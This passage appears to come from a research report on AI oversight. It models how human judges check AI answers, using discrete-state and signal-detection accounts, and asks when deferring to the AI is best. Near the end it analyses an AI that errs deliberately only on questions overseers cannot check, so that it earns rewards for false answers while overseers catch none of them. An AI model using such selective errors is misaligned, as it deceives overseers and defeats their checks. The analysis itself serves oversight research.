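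Their published calibration results give some support to the graded view. In human debates, judges who were less than 90% confident tended to be underconfident, so they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. A judge who says 70% and is right more than 70% of the time has learned something without becoming certain. The tree could explain this only if some judges who had verified the answer understated their confidence. In human consultancies, judges below 90% tended to be overconfident, so their middling probabilities were less informative.

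### Lessons from memory research

Psychologists have argued for decades over the same question about memory, and the discrete model in that debate has essentially the same structure as the oversight tree. According to *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, ROCs for recognition memory are almost always curved, which favours the view that memory evidence is graded.

The shape of a confidence-based curve isn't decisive, though. Suppose half of the judges who have verified an answer say 99% and the other half, more cautious, say 80%. The points will then form a curve even though every judge either verified the answer or learned nothing (own derivation). Some researchers have therefore looked for narrower tests. The University of Basel describes one by David Kellen that used only the confidence ratings for studied words that people had failed to recognise. In a discrete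 model, all of these failures come from the same state of ignorance, while in a graded model some can be nearer misses than others. The result favoured discrete states.

*Sometimes memory misleads* (Voormann, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues, 2024) tested a different prediction. If every error were a guess made in ignorance, the speed of an error should not predict how confident people are in the wrong answer. In the first experiment, 48 people judged quickly whether words were old or new, then rated their confidence about the same words. They were more confident in the wrong answer when their error had been fast than when it had been slow. The same relation appeared in a second experiment, where 16 people rated their confidence first and so can't have based it on remembering how fast they had answered. Some errors must therefore come from misleading memories.

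Oversight experiments could borrow this test by asking judges for a quick verdict and, separately, a confidence rating on the same argument. The equivalent of misleading memory would be misleading evidence, which the participants who became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them seem to have found. The oversight tree has no path for someone who finds a source that seems to prove a falsehood, so they end up in the same category as people who found nothing and sided with the AI.

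A model with discrete states can include such a path. Let *m* be the probability that an overseer becomes convinced of the wrong answer, whatever the AI says. With two options, the formula *h* + *w* − 1 then estimates *T* − *m* (own derivation). An estimate of 0.48 could mean that judges found the truth in 48% of sessions and were never misled, or that they found it in 58% and were convinced of the wrong answer in 10%. Earlier estimates of *T* are therefore better read as estimates of *T* − *m*.

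The answer may also depend on the task. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* found that discrete models better explained how people judged pairs of words, but notes that people may turn a continuous memory signal into all-or-none states to suit the task. Something similar seems likely in oversight. A judge who finds the sentence in which Pashkov plants the invoice can probably settle the question at once, whereas a judge comparing two characters' feelings has to weigh hints.

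### Advice against independent judgement

*Beyond AI advice* applies signal detection to 10 existing data sets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people who diagnosed skin lesions, spotted deepfakes, judged headlines and reviews, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers compared giving people an AI's advice with a method called the hybrid confirmation tree (unrelated to processing trees). In this method, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had worked without the AI.

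The hybrid method was more accurate in all 10 data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It takes a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases.

The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. The table shows what people did in those cases. The last two rows are this report's own calculations from the pooled rates.

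| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bias, *c* | +0.63 | −0.31 |

*Beyond AI advice* gives two reasons why advice works worse: people don't distinguish well enough between right and wrong advice, and they don't take enough of it. The pooled rates point mostly to the second. Tie-breakers were hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but they agreed with the AI far more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements. People who saw the advice mostly kept their original answers. On these averages, always siding with the AI in a disagreement would have done as well as the tie-breakers (own calculation). But the tasks differed widely. In judging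 whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people only needed to take more of the advice. In judging book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so advice would have matched the hybrid method only if people had been much better at telling right advice from wrong.

The researchers calculated each group's *d*′ and *c* and used them to predict which method would do better. The predictions were correct in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some where the AI explained its advice and some for people of different skill. This is good evidence that the researchers have identified what the comparison depends on, but it does not show that evidence is graded, because the predicted accuracy depends only on how often people accept right and wrong advice. Converting those two rates into *d*′ and *c* and back leaves them unchanged, and the tree's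 parameters would have given the same predictions (own derivation).

The AI's explanations produced no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or bias across 16 further conditions. When the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer would most want help, the hybrid method's accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than that of people who had seen the advice. The hybrid method is still more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time.

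### A race between two answers

Models of evidence accumulation add time to the graded account. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* applies such a model to an aircraft experiment. In the model, evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately while a person watches the display, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice can speed up the buildup for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow it down for the other one (inhibition). Strong excitation could trigger a response without any evidence from the display, which would be outright deference. Inhibition alone can't, because the recommended answer still needs evidence to reach its threshold.

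The researchers found mostly inhibition. When the advice was right, people answered about as fast as they did alone. When it was wrong but they still answered correctly, they took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02, as we would expect if the advice had inhibited the right answer. The scoring encouraged this caution, since people lost nine times as many points for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting right advice.

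This experiment also offers a small test of the tree, because it measured people's accuracy without advice. People were right 89% of the time alone, 94% with right advice and 73% with wrong advice. If people working alone either know the answer or guess, 89% accuracy implies that they know 78% of the answers. If they keep those answers when advised, 94% accuracy with right advice implies 84% with wrong advice, 11 points above the observed 73%. Signal detection, with the same *d*′ and a shifted cutoff, predicts 82% with wrong advice. If people had instead taken the advice without looking on enough trials to reach 94% with right advice, their accuracy with wrong advice would have been 49% (own calculation from rounded averages).

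The observed 73% lies between the last two predictions. Given the published standard errors, a shifted cutoff alone could still explain this result, but the tree could explain it only if people gave up answers they would have got right alone. A mixture of weighing the advice and sometimes simply taking it would fit best.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested that idea directly in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. People read numerical gauges and decided, with an automated aid, whether a signal was present. In one model, people shifted their cutoff towards the aid's answer on every trial. In another, they deferred completely on some trials and ignored the aid on the rest. A mixture of the two models fitted best, so some of the deference may be all-or-nothing even if the evidence is graded.

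*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) had hinted at this earlier. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Of seven strategies for combining two opinions, their results came closest to the two least efficient: settling every disagreement with the aid by a coin flip, and following the aid in 93% of disagreements, to match its reliability. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 87% of the time with the first strategy and 92% with the second (own calculation), both below the 93% they would get by always copying the aid.

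How people use advice also changes with its quality. *Automated decision aids* compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. People mostly treated the 75% aid as an advisor, and its advice influenced how they processed the display. With the 95% aid, the advice counted directly as evidence for the response, more so in people who said they trusted the aid more. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better.

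Oversight researchers therefore can't safely measure *T* with a consultant who is wrong half the time and assume the same *T* for an assistant that is nearly always right. They would have to vary the error rate within one experiment, as *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley) did with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People may also try less hard. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people reduced their effort when the AI made a confident prediction.

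### When deferring is the right decision

An overseer whose check has failed still has to answer, and deferring to the AI can be the best option, even though many of the results so far make deference look like a failure. If judges kept the *T* of 0.48 and *b* of 0.77 from human consultancy while working with an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would be right 85% of the time, less often than the AI alone. If they sided with the AI after every failed check, they would be right 95% of the time (own calculation). By rejecting 23% of the answers they couldn't check, they reject nine right answers for every wrong one.

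The graded model also favours accepting more, but promises less. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best cutoff when both kinds of error cost the same. For an AI that is right with probability *p*, it is:

*c*\* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*′

The table applies this to judges with a *d*′ of 1.43 (own calculation, assuming *T* and *d*′ stay the same at every level of AI accuracy).

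| AI accuracy | Judges as readily accepting as in consultancy | Tree: side after every failed check | Signal detection: best cutoff | Wrong answers caught at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| 75% | 81% | 87% | 82% | 48% |
| 90% | 85% | 95% | 91% | 20% |
| 99% | 88% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.6% |

When checking is all-or-nothing, as in the tree, judges can defer to the AI on everything they can't check without detecting fewer errors. They still catch 48% of wrong answers, because they have verified that those answers are wrong. If evidence is graded, every step towards accepting lets through errors that the judge had some reason to doubt. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the most accurate policy then catches only a fifth of the AI's errors and is just one percentage point more accurate than accepting every answer.

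Even in the tree, overseers should side with the AI after an inconclusive check only if its answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose overseers can confirm 95% of right answers but expose only 20% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an inconclusive check lowers the chance that its answer is right from 90% to 36% (own calculation), so overseers should reject the answer.

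All of this assumes that the AI doesn't choose where to make errors. An AI that errs deliberately could do so only on questions that overseers can't check. Suppose overseers can check 48% of the questions, and the AI answers all of those correctly but gives enough false answers to the rest to be right 90% of the time overall. It is then right on 81% of the questions they can't check. Always siding with the AI is still the most accurate policy, at 90% compared with 83% for judges with a *b* of 0.77, but overseers who do so catch none of its errors (own calculation). If the AI is learning from their verdicts, it gets the same reward for false answers as for true ones on the questions they can't check.

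The case for deferring also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under the scoring in the aircraft experiment, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least an 83% chance of being right (own calculation), so an overseer should reject the answers with an 81% chance. If a deliberate error could do much more harm than a mistake in that experiment, a good overall record is a weak reason to accept an answer that nobody could check, especially since the AI could have earned that record on other questions.

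If overseers can report that a check failed, instead of having to accept or reject the answer, the organisation can decide to accept unchecked answers where errors would do little harm and withhold them elsewhere. Researchers would also get a direct count of failed checks, which they can't get from a forced choice between two answers.
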